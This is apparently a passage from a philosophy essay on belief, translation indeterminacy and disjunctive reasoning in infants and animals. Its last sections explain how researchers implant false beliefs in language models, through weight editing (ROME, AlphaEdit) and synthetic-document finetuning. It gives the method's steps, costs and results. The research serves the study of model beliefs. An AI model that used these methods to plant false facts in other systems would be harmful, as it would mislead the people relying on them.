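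Harman (1968), in *An introduction to 'translation and meaning' chapter two of Word and Object*, defended Quine's thesis with an example from arithmetic. Mathematicians can do arithmetic using only sets, or collections, if they choose a set to stand for each number, and they can choose these sets in more than one way. In John von Neumann's scheme, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations* describes, 0 is the empty set and each later number is the set of all the numbers before it. In Ernst Zermelo's earlier scheme, 0 is also the empty set, but each later number is a set whose only member is the number just before it.

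| Number | Von Neumann | Zermelo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | the empty set |
| 1 | {0} | {0} |
| 2 | {0, 1} | {1} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {2} |
| 4 | {0, 1, 2, 3} | {3} |
| 5 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} | {4} |

On von Neumann's scheme, 3 is a member of 5. On Zermelo's it isn't, because the only member of 5 is 4.

However, the two schemes agree on every theorem of arithmetic. On both, every number has a next number, no two numbers have the same next number, 0 doesn't come after any number, and we can reach every number by starting at 0 and going up one step at a time. These are essentially Peano's axioms of arithmetic. To add 3 to 104 on either scheme, we take three steps up from 104 and arrive at 107. Each step adds one more member to the set on von Neumann's scheme, and puts the old set inside a new one on Zermelo's.

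The sentence "3 is less than 5" is also true on both schemes, but for different reasons. On von Neumann's, 3 is a member of 5. On Zermelo's, we get 5 by putting 3 inside a set and then putting that set inside another.

Philosophers had already noticed that nothing in arithmetic favours either scheme. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagined a child called Ernie who learns about sets first and then discovers that some of them are what other people call numbers. Ernie can prove Peano's axioms, and so could a child who had learned the other scheme. The two would disagree only about questions such as whether 3 is a member of 5. Benacerraf concluded that numbers are not sets at all.

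Suppose we want to translate a foreign speaker's arithmetic into the language of sets. Two schemes make her theorems true, and nothing she says or does favours either. If her sentence expressed a proposition that belonged to no particular language, the correct translation would be the one that expressed the same proposition. Harman concluded from this example, as Quine reported, that what philosophers call propositional attitudes are really attitudes to sentences. We can say what a foreign speaker believes only relative to some scheme for translating her sentences into ours.

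Quine had claimed that rival translators could agree on everything except translation. The philosopher Robert Kirk noticed that translators who disagree about a foreign sentence will also disagree, in their own language, about what the speaker said. Quine conceded that he should also have made an exception for reports of what people say and believe. He welcomed Harman's conclusion and approved of Harman's treatment of beliefs as hypothetical states of the nervous system.

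Harman himself noted that the example is limited because the sentences on which the schemes disagree have no clear truth value until someone chooses a scheme. People at a lemonade stand have no opinion about whether 3 is a member of 5. Darmstadter's *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* discusses the more troubling possibility that two equally legitimate translations of a sentence differ in truth value. Someone who sincerely accepted the sentence would then seem to have a true belief on one translation and a false belief on the other. The example of numbers helps us understand how this could happen but gives little reason to think that it happens with "a quarter is worth 25 cents".

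### What a stored sentence would settle

Suppose that neuroscientists find a state in Ned's brain that is his belief that 3 is less than 5. It has separable parts, and one of them also occurs in his belief that 104 + 3 = 107. They can tell when the state formed and what it causes. But they can translate the part for 3 as either {0, 1, 2} or {2}, because its conceptual role is the same on both translations. On Harman's view, then, a stored sentence can be a definite inner state even if its content has no unique translation into our words.

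This limits the comparison between a belief and a virus. Looking inside Ned might settle whether he has a certain inner sentence, but not which of our sentences gives its meaning. Dennett reached a similar result without assuming inner sentences. He allowed that two interpretations of someone's behaviour might be equally good, as Harman did for two translations of an inner sentence. Both could say that there is no further fact about what the person believes, although they disagree about what underlies the belief.

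Harman's later paper *Indeterminacy, Relativity, and Behaviorism* distinguishes between immanent notions of meaning and reference, which we apply within our own language, and transcendent notions, which we apply across languages. This distinction avoids the seemingly absurd suggestion that Ned doesn't know what his own word "three" refers to. He can truly say that it refers to three, and rival translations don't cast doubt on this because he isn't translating anything. Indeterminacy arises only when someone compares Ned's language with another. We make such a comparison even when we attribute a belief to another English speaker, but we hardly notice because we usually take her words to mean what ours do.

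### Why rival interpretations are rare

In everyday life, people seldom face two complete interpretations of a friend with no way to choose between them. Dennett wrote in *True Believers* that attributing familiar beliefs seems about as objective and reliable as counting beans in a dish. He explained this by comparing interpretation to code-breaking, in which long messages seldom have two solutions.

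A simple code replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The message "QXZ" could then mean "cat", "dog" or any other three-letter word without a repeated letter. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, one for each way of rearranging the 26 letters. But most strings of letters aren't English, so each additional letter in the message rules out, on average, roughly eight in nine of the remaining keys. After about 28 letters, we should expect only one readable solution. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the general principle in the 1940s.

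People give their interpreters a lot of evidence. If we suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, that belief has to fit how he counts his takings, what he pays for sweets, and what he says when his sister offers him 24 pennies for a quarter. We could keep the supposition by adding strange beliefs about sweets and sisters, but each addition would create new problems. Dennett thought that facts like these about what people do or would do rule out rival interpretations in practice, and he saw no need for a special fact about what the boy really means.

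The comparison also suggests why the boy's mistake is hard to interpret. A single wrong handful of coins is like a very short message, and he corrects himself before we learn more. Anyone choosing between rival interpretations of a chatbot would also need to ask how many of them its answers rule out.

But the comparison doesn't help with von Neumann's and Zermelo's numbers. A longer message rules out a solution only if the solution stops making sense. Since both schemes agree on every theorem, no amount of arithmetic by the speaker would favour either. Quine thought that a translator could construct similar rivals for most of what anyone says, whereas Dennett usually claimed only that there may be no deeper fact in some cases. Such rivals don't change what we expect people to do, so we can ignore them when predicting behaviour. They are a problem only for someone who insists that exactly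 one attribution is correct.

Werning, in *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation*, argues that meanings are more determinate than Quine allowed. Quine thought that the meanings of observation sentences, such as "it is raining", depend on the sensory stimulation that leads people to accept them. Werning starts from these meanings and tries to prove that there is only one way, up to isomorphism, to extend them to all the words in such sentences. Two systems are isomorphic if we can match their members one to one so that all the relevant relations stay the same. Von Neumann's and Zermelo's numbers are isomorphic, since each has a first number followed by an endless series. So a proof of this kind could rule out many rival translations and still allow some like Harman's.

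### Causes in the world

Realists about content also reply that a word's meaning depends on its causal links to the world as well as on how people use it in reasoning. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the causal theory of reference, on which people introduce a word for certain samples. *Causal theories of reference* describes a version on which the word then refers to whatever has the same essential structure as most of those samples. If people first used "water" for the liquid in a certain lake, the word applies to H₂O everywhere, even if they know no chemistry. An interpretation that made "water" refer to some other clear liquid would be wrong, however well it fitted what they said.

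A causal link can rule out some interpretations. Suppose the boy learned the word "quarter" from people who were handing him quarters. We then have good reason to think he uses it for those coins, even if he is wrong about what they are worth. But the theory offers no obvious way to choose between the two sets for 3, because neither set has ever caused anyone to say "three". It also has difficulty with "gavagai", since anything that a rabbit causes, its attached parts cause too.

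Dennett argued that causes don't always settle content, even for words about physical things. He imagined a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas they have called glug so far is methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, another explosive gas, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any explosive gas made of hydrogen and carbon. The original samples have both the structure of methane and the more general structure of a hydrocarbon, so saying that the word applies to anything with the same structure doesn't settle which structure matters. The tribe has never had any reason to consider this.

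Fodor's test for "horse", which is whether cows would trigger the word if horses didn't, doesn't seem to help either. The tribe can't tell the two gases apart, so whatever makes methane trigger "glug" makes acetylene trigger it too. A realist could insist that there is a correct answer nobody can discover, but it is hard to see what would make it correct if the tribe's past use of the word, its present habits and the chemistry of both gases don't settle the question.

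Dennett made a similar point about the "two-bitser", his name for the part of a vending machine that enters a certain state when someone puts in a quarter. A metal disc of the right size and weight puts it in the same state. We say that the machine has mistaken the disc for a quarter, because its makers built it to accept quarters. But if the state meant "whatever causes this state", it would be about discs as well, and the machine could never make a mistake. Dennett concluded that the laws of nature alone don't determine what the state means. Realists can answer that a child has a history of learning and a much richer set of causal links than a vending machine. They are right, and these differences probably rule out most silly interpretations of what a child says.

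Harman could accept much of the causal reply, because his conceptual roles include perception and action as well as inference. In *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), he calls this version of conceptual role semantics "nonsolipsistic", meaning that the roles extend beyond the thinker's head. He can therefore say that the boy's mental word for quarters is about those coins partly because the boy sees them, handles them and puts them in his box. These connections would settle which coins the boy was thinking about, but not whether he briefly took one of them to be worth 23 cents.

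## Infants and animals that reason by elimination

We can narrow down what the boy at the lemonade stand believed by asking him about coins and sums. Infants and baboons can't answer questions, so psychologists hide toys or food and watch where the subjects look or reach. Some of these experiments test for an inference called the disjunctive syllogism: the toy is in A or B, it isn't in A, so it is in B.

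The inference resembles Ned's reasoning about the conference. The thought that the toy is in A or B seems to have a part for each possibility and something that joins them. The thought that it isn't in A repeats one of those parts and adds a "not". If a creature reaches the conclusion because its thoughts have these parts, it has a mental "or" and a mental "not". These experiments matter to Harman because, if such a creature speaks no language, sentence-like thought can't begin with English.

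### Two cups and four

In 2004, the psychologist Josep Call introduced a test in which an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, shows the subject that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. Some apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots choose the other cup, and so do toddlers. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, tested 24 children aged 23 months with a ball and two buckets. The children chose the correct bucket on 78.5 per cent of trials.

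A child can pass this test without using "or". She may avoid bucket A because she has just seen that it is empty, and go to B, the only other bucket, with no opinion about what is in it. Or she may have two separate thoughts, that the ball may be in A and that it may be in B. When she sees that A is empty, she drops the first thought and keeps the second. She then looks in B because she thinks the ball might be there, without having concluded that it must be.

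Mody and Carey used four cups and two stickers to tell these children apart from ones who really use "or". They hid one sticker in one of the two cups on the left (A or B) and the other in one of the two on the right (C or D). A second adult then picked a cup, which was always empty, before the child chose. If the empty cup was A, a child who had thought "A or B" should choose B, because it must contain a sticker, while C and D each have only an even chance. A child who has merely crossed A off a list of possible places has no reason to prefer B, so she should choose it about one time in three. Each round ended when somebody found a sticker, so the children had a reason to pick the sure cup straight away.

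The children had practised with three cups, two in a pair and one on its own. The single cup certainly contained a sticker, so they could choose it without eliminating anything. Each age group had 24 children.

| Age | Chose the sure cup of three | Chose the sure cup of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest children almost never picked the cup they had seen was empty, but they chose at random among the other three. Perhaps they had no mental "or", which would fit the fact that children start saying "or" at about age three. But the experiment couldn't rule out that the children had trouble keeping four cups and two stickers in mind.

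The older children didn't succeed entirely without language either. During practice, the second adult explained some of her choices aloud, saying that the sticker on one side could be in either of two cups, but the sticker on the other side must be in the single cup. Older children may have learned from this what sort of cup to look for.

### One guess for each pair

*Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) describes a later proposal by Brian Leahy and Susan Carey that young children and animals don't represent possibilities at all. On their proposal, children and animals guess where the reward is and treat the guess as a fact until something contradicts it. This would make even success hard to interpret.

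Suppose a child guesses that the stickers are in B and C. Seeing that A is empty doesn't contradict her guess, so she still thinks both have stickers and picks either one. If she had guessed A and C, she would have to move her first guess to B, and would again pick either B or C. In both cases she chooses B half the time. We should therefore compare the children's scores with 50 per cent as well as 33 per cent.

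Mody and Carey's published statistics imply that the three-year-olds' average was only about one and a half standard errors above 50 per cent, and the four-year-olds' about two. (The standard error measures how much an average from a sample of this size tends to vary by chance.) The five-year-olds' average was about five standard errors above, so single guesses can't plausibly account for it. A later preprint with two further experiments, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, calls earlier results mixed but concludes that three-year-olds can make the inference.

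In another test, the first cup contains a sticker. Each pair has only one, so the child should now switch to the other pair. Jones and Call report that children don't do this reliably until they are five. But in the same study, even 2½-year-olds stayed with the pair on 72 per cent of trials when the first cup was empty, twice the rate in the table. Both results make sense if young children tend to choose the cup beside the one somebody has just handled.

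Words seem to help children reason by elimination. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, an experimenter told children that a cup was empty. The 2½-year-olds then chose the sure cup on 54.2 per cent of trials and the three-year-olds on 58.1 per cent. Both rates were above one in three but close to what single guesses would produce. In *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, children took a test without words after a short training. The 2½-year-olds passed if they had heard sentences such as "there is no coin in the cup" during training, and failed otherwise.

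Harman's incorporation view would lead us to expect this sort of result, because the children seem to have gained something they could keep thinking with after the talking stopped. However, the sentences contained a "no" but not an "or", and they may only have drawn attention to the empty cup.

### What infants expect to see

Infants too young to follow instructions can still show surprise, which psychologists usually measure by how long they look. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, showed short films to infants of 12 and 19 months, 24 in each experiment. Two objects with identical tops, such as a doll and an umbrella, went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, so the infant couldn't tell which it was. Then the screen came down and revealed the umbrella, which meant the cup had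 to hold the doll.

Finally the cup turned to show its contents. The 19-month-olds looked for an average of 10.5 seconds when it held a second umbrella and 7.7 seconds when it held the doll. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds, respectively. But the infants might have been reacting only to seeing an umbrella twice in a row.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues therefore made another film, in which the screen stayed up and the umbrella came out from behind it and went back. Then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time the doll was the impossible outcome, since it had to be in the cup. Infants of both ages looked longer at the doll, the younger ones for 6.1 seconds compared with 4.2 for the umbrella. Surprise at seeing the same thing twice would have made them look longer at the umbrella.

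They also looked for signs of the inference as it happened, by comparing this film with one in which the infants had seen the object go into the cup and had nothing to work out. When the umbrella emerged, the infants' pupils widened more in the film that required an inference, and they shifted their gaze from the umbrella to the cup on 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent in the other film. These signs helped to predict which infants would later look longer at the impossible outcome, but only in the film that required an inference. Thirty adults reacted in much the same way, but faster.

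Infants also seem able to use the conclusion for other purposes. In the four experiments of *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants identified a hidden object by elimination. They then used its identity to judge whether someone's action fitted what they knew of her preferences and, in the last experiment, to learn a new preference.

All this is good evidence that something happens in an infant's head when the umbrella appears and affects what she expects, but it is weaker evidence that she has a mental "or". She may simply keep separate mental records for the doll and the umbrella. When she sees the umbrella, she would match it to its record, leaving the doll's record for the cup. Matching that record to the cup could widen her pupils and draw her eyes there. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues accepted that the infants' reasoning might depend on sophisticated ways of tracking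 objects rather than on language-like structures. *A Continuity in Logical Development*, a study of toddlers, similarly allows that a child could represent alternatives with an operator such as "or" or with a list of mutually exclusive mental models.

Object tracking would also help explain why one-year-olds seem to make an inference that children of two and a half fail to make. The films show only two objects, and the infants don't have to choose anything.

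### Parrots, baboons and apes

Griffin, a Grey parrot, has the highest score on the four-cup task. Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018) tested him in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot*. He could name objects, colours and shapes in English but knew no words for "not", "or" or "if". With three cups, he chose the cup sure to hold a reward on 33 of 40 trials. With four, he did so on 15 of 16 trials (94 per cent), compared with 76 per cent for the five-year-old children.

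Griffin had already completed about 60 trials with four cups, on which he did badly because he favoured one colour or had hurt his foot. He might have learned from them to choose whichever cup stood next to the empty one. So the experimenters added eight trials on which they hid a single nut on one side and then showed him an empty cup on the other. If he had been following that rule, he would have chosen the cup beside the empty one, but he never did. On six of the eight trials he chose a cup on the side with the nut, although either cup there might have held it.

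In *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the study with three other birds. An article by the pet-bird company Lafeber reports that all three did at least as well as five-year-olds. The results come from one laboratory and four parrots, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a creature needs the word "or" to pass. Griffin's visual memory is about as good as an adult human's, so the task's memory demands may explain much of the young children's difficulty.

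Primates have done less well. Jones and Call describe a study in which nine olive baboons chose one cup and then another. Four passed the preliminary tests. Three of these stayed with the same pair of cups more often than chance after finding an empty cup, but when they found food first, they switched pairs no more often than chance.

Jones and Call tested 19 apes of four species. An ape that picks at random from the three remaining cups will switch pairs 67 per cent of the time. When an experimenter removed the first cup and it was empty, the apes should have stayed with the same pair, but they switched on 60 per cent of trials. They switched on 69 per cent when it contained food. A five-year-old orangutan did far better when she made both choices herself, switching 8 per cent of the time after an empty cup and 89 per cent after finding food.

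She could have got these scores by following the rule "stay if you lose, switch if you win". The experimenters therefore retested her and the other most successful apes, along with some new chimpanzees, and on some trials hid both pieces of food in the same pair. On those trials, an ape that found food should stay with that pair. When these trials were mixed in, the apes that had taken part before no longer adjusted their choices on the ordinary trials. Jones and Call concluded that the apes couldn't apply the inference flexibly, though they suspected that the task demanded too much memory and attention to be a fair test of reasoning.

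They had more success with two cups. A chimpanzee chose a cup, watched the experimenter discard the other one, and could then exchange its cup for half a piece of food. Chimpanzees took the half piece more often if they had seen food in the discarded cup. They evidently connected the contents of the two cups. But an animal that keeps track of one piece of food and sees somebody throw it away can know that the food is gone without representing "or".

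### Odds instead of "or"

The philosopher Michael Rescorla has proposed another way to pass, which Mody and Carey discuss. An animal might have a mental map that gives each place a probability of containing food. Suppose it gives A and B a 45 per cent chance each, with a 10 per cent chance that the food is in neither. If A turns out to be empty, the chance that the food is in B rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82 per cent. C and D stay at 45 per cent each, so the animal chooses B. The animal is never certain and nothing on its map means "or", but learning about A still changes its estimate for B because the probabilities for one piece of food must add up to one.

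Mody and Carey thought their older children were probably reasoning deductively, because they chose the sure cup as often after an elimination as when they had seen the sticker go into a single cup. But children using the map would choose in nearly the same way. If they allowed the same 10 per cent for mistakes, they would give the single cup a 90 per cent chance and the cup left after an elimination 82 per cent, both far better than the 45 per cent for each cup in the other pair.

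A map of places is less useful when the alternatives aren't places. Pepperberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Mody with a machine that lights up or plays music only when certain blocks are on it. Blocks A and B together activate it, and so do C and D, but A alone does not. Children of three to five tended to choose B, while 2½-year-olds chose equally among B, C and D. The same change appears at the same age with cups and with blocks, which suggests that the older children have a more general way of representing alternatives. Feiman, Mody and Carey adapted both tasks for infants in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy* (2022). But a general way of representing alternatives could still use probabilities, and the children who clearly have one are old enough to talk.

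### The Best Game in Town

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023) used experiments like these to defend the language of thought hypothesis in *The Best Game in Town*, a paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They listed six properties of language-like representation.

| Property | Example from the cups |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One part stands for the cup and another for the sticker |
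| Role-filler independence | The part for the red cup is the same whether the cup holds something or something hides it |
| Predicate–argument structure | "Empty" applies to a particular cup |
| Logical operators | "Or" joins two possibilities and "not" excludes one |
| Inferential promiscuity | The conclusion can feed into many other inferences, not only into a search |
| Abstract conceptual content | "Container" covers cups, buckets and boxes, whatever they look like |

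A representation could have some of these properties without the others, but Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors argued that they tend to occur together in conscious reasoning, adult perception, and the thinking of infants and animals, and that the language of thought hypothesis explains why. They did not claim that all thinking works this way, and their argument does not depend on Fodor's claim that the code is innate.

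The simpler explanation of the infant films threatens their view less than it might seem to. They consider the mental records we use to track objects language-like in several respects, because each record picks out an object and attributes features to it. If infants solve the problem with two such records, they may have mental subjects and predicates without having a mental "or".

The journal published the article with many commentaries. Carey, who had helped run both the four-cup experiment and the study of Griffin, questioned whether creatures without language use mental symbols for logical connectives. Jean-Rémy Hochmann found no convincing evidence that infants have discrete symbols for abstract relations and suggested that their language of thought is incomplete. David Chalmers distinguished the claim that thoughts have structure from Fodor's stronger claim that thinking consists of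 operations on symbols. He rejected the stronger claim and thought the article had defended only the weaker one.

Carey's objection is the most damaging to any use of the elimination experiments, because those experiments bear most directly on logical operators, and maps, object records and single guesses can each explain some of the successes. Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors can reply that a language of thought need not have all six properties. This protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to say what would count against it. Dennett's qualified endorsement of the hypothesis did not resolve this difficulty. Chalmers's distinction also matters for Harman, whose argument about Ned requires a belief's structure to affect what the belief causes, but does not require the brain to work like a digital computer.

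### Explaining a toddler's search

Dennett's account doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. If a toddler goes to B, we can say that she thinks the ball is in B, or only that she thinks it may be there. Both attributions lead to the same prediction with two cups but different predictions with four, so the four-cup task is a good way to choose between them from the intentional stance. If Griffin turns out to use a map with odds and a five-year-old a mental "or", Dennett could still say that both believe the food is in B, as he did with Mary and Sally. He would treat the difference as a discovery about what makes each of them so predictable.

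The infants' pupil responses are some evidence against Harman's own worry that all belief might be merely implicit. Their pupils change when the evidence arrives, and the change helps predict what the infant will later find surprising. This looks more like a state with causes and effects than an abstraction like a line of longitude. Harman's view would need little change if the state turned out to be more like a picture or a map than a sentence.

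The two-cup task gives less support to Harman's argument from common sense. We naturally say that the toddler went to B because she knew the ball was in A or B and saw that it wasn't in A. This explanation treats her beliefs as structured causes, as our explanation of Ned does, and it predicts her choice correctly. But at two and a half, most children still choose among four cups as if they had no such belief. Harman said that a better explanation could remove our reason for believing in the structure, and there may already be one for these children. The case for structured beliefs is stronger for Ned, because he can use his belief in more ways.

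## Putting a belief in by surgery or by training

If Ned's belief about the conference is a sentence in his brain, a surgeon who knew the code could give someone else the same belief by writing that sentence in their brain. In his short filmed talk *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett used an operation like this to argue that the brain can't store beliefs as a library of sentences. The talk returns to the idea of brain writing from his 1975 paper. Nobody can perform the operation on a person, but researchers now try something similar on language models.

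### An older brother in Cleveland

Suppose you are an only child, and a surgeon wires into your brain the belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When you wake up, he asks whether you have any brothers or sisters. If he has done his work well, you say that you have an older brother in Cleveland, and he then asks for your brother's name.

Dennett thought one of several things would have to happen. You might start inventing details, and say that your brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. In that case the surgeon has put in something that generates many beliefs. Or you might be astonished at what you just said, because you know that you are an only child. The supposed belief then disappears as soon as you think about it, and Dennett denied that it was ever a belief. Or you might keep insisting both that you are an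 only child and that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. Dennett thought we would then conclude that something odd in your brain had made you fixate on a sentence, as a parrot might, without believing it.

Dennett concluded that beliefs "come in systems", unlike sentences, which can be written down on their own. You can hardly believe that you have an older brother without also believing that your parents had a child before you, and that this child was once a boy. Philosophers call this view holism, and Dennett thought no theory of belief could succeed without it.

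The patient lacks more than his brother's name. Suppose a DNA test shows that you have an older brother in Cleveland. You wouldn't know his name either, but you could say how you found out about him. You would wonder what your parents had been hiding, and you would probably want to meet him. The surgeon could try to give the patient a similar background by wiring in a memory of a letter from the laboratory, but then he would have to decide who signed the letter, when it came and what the patient's parents said about it.

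The fact that the patient drops the idea on reflection doesn't settle much either. Whether a state counts as a belief seems to depend more on what it does than on how long it lasts. A woman who wakes up on Monday thinking it is Sunday may switch off her alarm and then remember. Her mistake lasted no longer than the patient's, but it seems natural to say she briefly believed it was Sunday, because that explains why she switched off the alarm. If the patient had started looking up flights to Cleveland before he caught himself, we might say the same of him.

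Harman could agree with Dennett about the patient who only repeats the sentence, because for Harman a mental sentence gets its content from its conceptual role. People who think they have an older brother infer that they have a sibling, and may send him a birthday card. An inscription that produces one spoken sentence and nothing else has almost none of this role, so it doesn't mean "I have an older brother" in the patient's brain, even if an identical inscription would mean this in somebody else's.

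The case therefore refutes only the view that a sentence has its content by itself and that having it in the brain is enough for belief. Even Fodor, who thought that mental words get their meanings one at a time, could avoid the objection, because the patient's reasoning makes no use of the sentence. Stored sentences could produce everything Dennett describes. A brain that checked each new sentence against its old ones would reject the sentence about the brother in Cleveland, and one that filled gaps instead would come up with Alfonso.

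### Overwriting a single fact

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It calculates this prediction using billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. As the model reads a particular text, it computes temporary numbers called activations.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that locates a fact in a model's weights and overwrites it without retraining the model. This is probably the closest anyone has come to performing Dennett's operation. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEdit, a more recent method of the same general kind.

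Suppose we want to edit a model so that it gives Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. We run the model on "The capital of France is Paris" and record its activations at the end of the subject. These numbers serve as a key. We treat one table of weights as a store that returns a value for each key, and change it so that this key returns the value for Rome instead of the one for Paris.

The simplest such change is easy to write down. Let W be the table, k the key, v = Wk the value it now returns, and v* the value we want. We replace W with

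W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

If we apply the new table to k, we get v + (v* − v), which is v*. For any other key q, the output changes by (v* − v) multiplied by (k·q)/(k·k), which measures how much q overlaps with k. If the overlap is zero, the output stays the same, and if it is a tenth, the output changes by a tenth of (v* − v). ROME and AlphaEdit use more elaborate versions of this update, designed to protect the model's other knowledge.

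Protecting other knowledge helps when we want to change one association, but it makes changing a belief harder. If Rome became the capital of France, the French parliament would presumably meet there, and Italy might need a new capital. Sentences about the French parliament or the Italian government may have quite different keys, so they will keep their old endings unless we edit them too.

To implant whole stories, Slocum and colleagues broke each one into single-sentence claims and edited the model for each claim. The claims were hard to word. If a claim mentions only "the amendment" passing by 52 per cent to 48, the model can't connect it with the rest of the story. If it specifies a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas, the key contains traces of the extra words, and the edit may attach the new value to them instead of to the amendment.

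The edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of the false story, but they didn't apply it consistently, and making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help. They were rather like the patient who can mention his brother but can't say anything else about him. This was a hard test for AlphaEdit, though, because methods of this kind are designed for simple associations between two things, not for stories.

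### Forty thousand documents

Training on false documents has worked better. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method for doing this. One of the false claims it used was that cakes should be baked at 450°F (232°C), when the usual advice is 350°F (177°C).

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true.
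2. Summarise the description as a list of key facts.
3. Have a language model think up kinds of documents that might mention each key fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and then write many examples of each.
4. Have it check and revise the documents so that they agree with the description.
5. Train the target model to predict the text of the documents, as it learned to predict ordinary text in the first place.

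Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents for each false fact. Slocum and colleagues, who adopted the method with some changes, estimate that this is about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and costs about $80 per fact. The models' answers usually began to favor the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

At first the method made models bring up the implanted subjects where they weren't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents that exaggerated the success of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio. The researchers made this problem much rarer by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each false document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict. The final models still brought up the implanted subjects somewhat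 more often than the original model did.

This method tries to insert a group of related beliefs rather than a single one. The description in the first step includes reasons for the false fact and some of its consequences, and the documents spread these over many subjects. In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different kinds there were, down to a set made up entirely of paraphrases of the original description. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the false fact, but it greatly improved their ability to use the fact in reasoning about other things. Repetition was enough to make a model say that cakes need a hot oven, but the documents had to connect hot ovens with many other subjects before it would plan a bakery accordingly.

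### Using it, defending it and representing it

Wang and colleagues loosely defined believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", which is very close to Dennett's view. Slocum and colleagues, who cite Dennett, also wanted the belief to survive criticism and to resemble the model's other knowledge internally.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they also tried editing the weights with AlphaEdit and, separately, stating the false fact in the model's instructions. For each fact, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and they used the set that worked best. A language model then judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The scores leave out ambiguous answers, which may make the models look more decided than they were.

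One group of tests measured whether the models would use the fact without a reminder. The models had to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they get. Models trained on the false documents generally used the false temperature in these tasks, as did models given it in their instructions, but the edited models mostly did not.

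Other tests challenged the belief. The experimenters told models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a passage based on the false fact, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. The document-trained models usually maintained the false fact and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model of it. Models that had only received instructions often gave it up.

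To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did so when asked open questions, but struggled to keep up the pretence when also told to examine its own reasoning. The document-trained models continued to defend most of the false facts in the same situation. This makes pretence a less likely explanation, although a model with more practice might pretend more persistently.

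Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce acceptance of the false facts either. The researchers implanted six of them in a second model, Qwen3-32B, and tried different ways of making it reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. It rarely revised a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

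Wang and colleagues also translated their tests into several other languages and got roughly the same results. This suggests the training did more than strengthen a few English sentences. The finding counts slightly against the idea that the model thinks in whatever language it was taught in, but Harman could reply that a good translation may have a very similar role to the original.

Both groups compared the implanted facts with genuine knowledge using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property such as truth from a model's activations. The usual probes classified most of the false facts as true and the corresponding true facts as false. But they gave the same results for models that had only received instructions, and those models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. So a probe can classify a false fact as true even when the model has no lasting belief in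 it.

Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and added to the test 20 true facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to tell true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour after training on documents | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
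|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Fits the false fact | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Fits the false fact | Missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly fits the false fact | Yes |
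| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fits it in some tasks but often not under scrutiny | Yes |

The success with recent events is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters chose newsworthy events. These tended to be surprising, so the false version was often more plausible even to the original model. For the other facts, a probe might detect something irrelevant to belief. For example, the false documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe that detected this difference wouldn't show that the model disbelieved them.

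### Facts that didn't take

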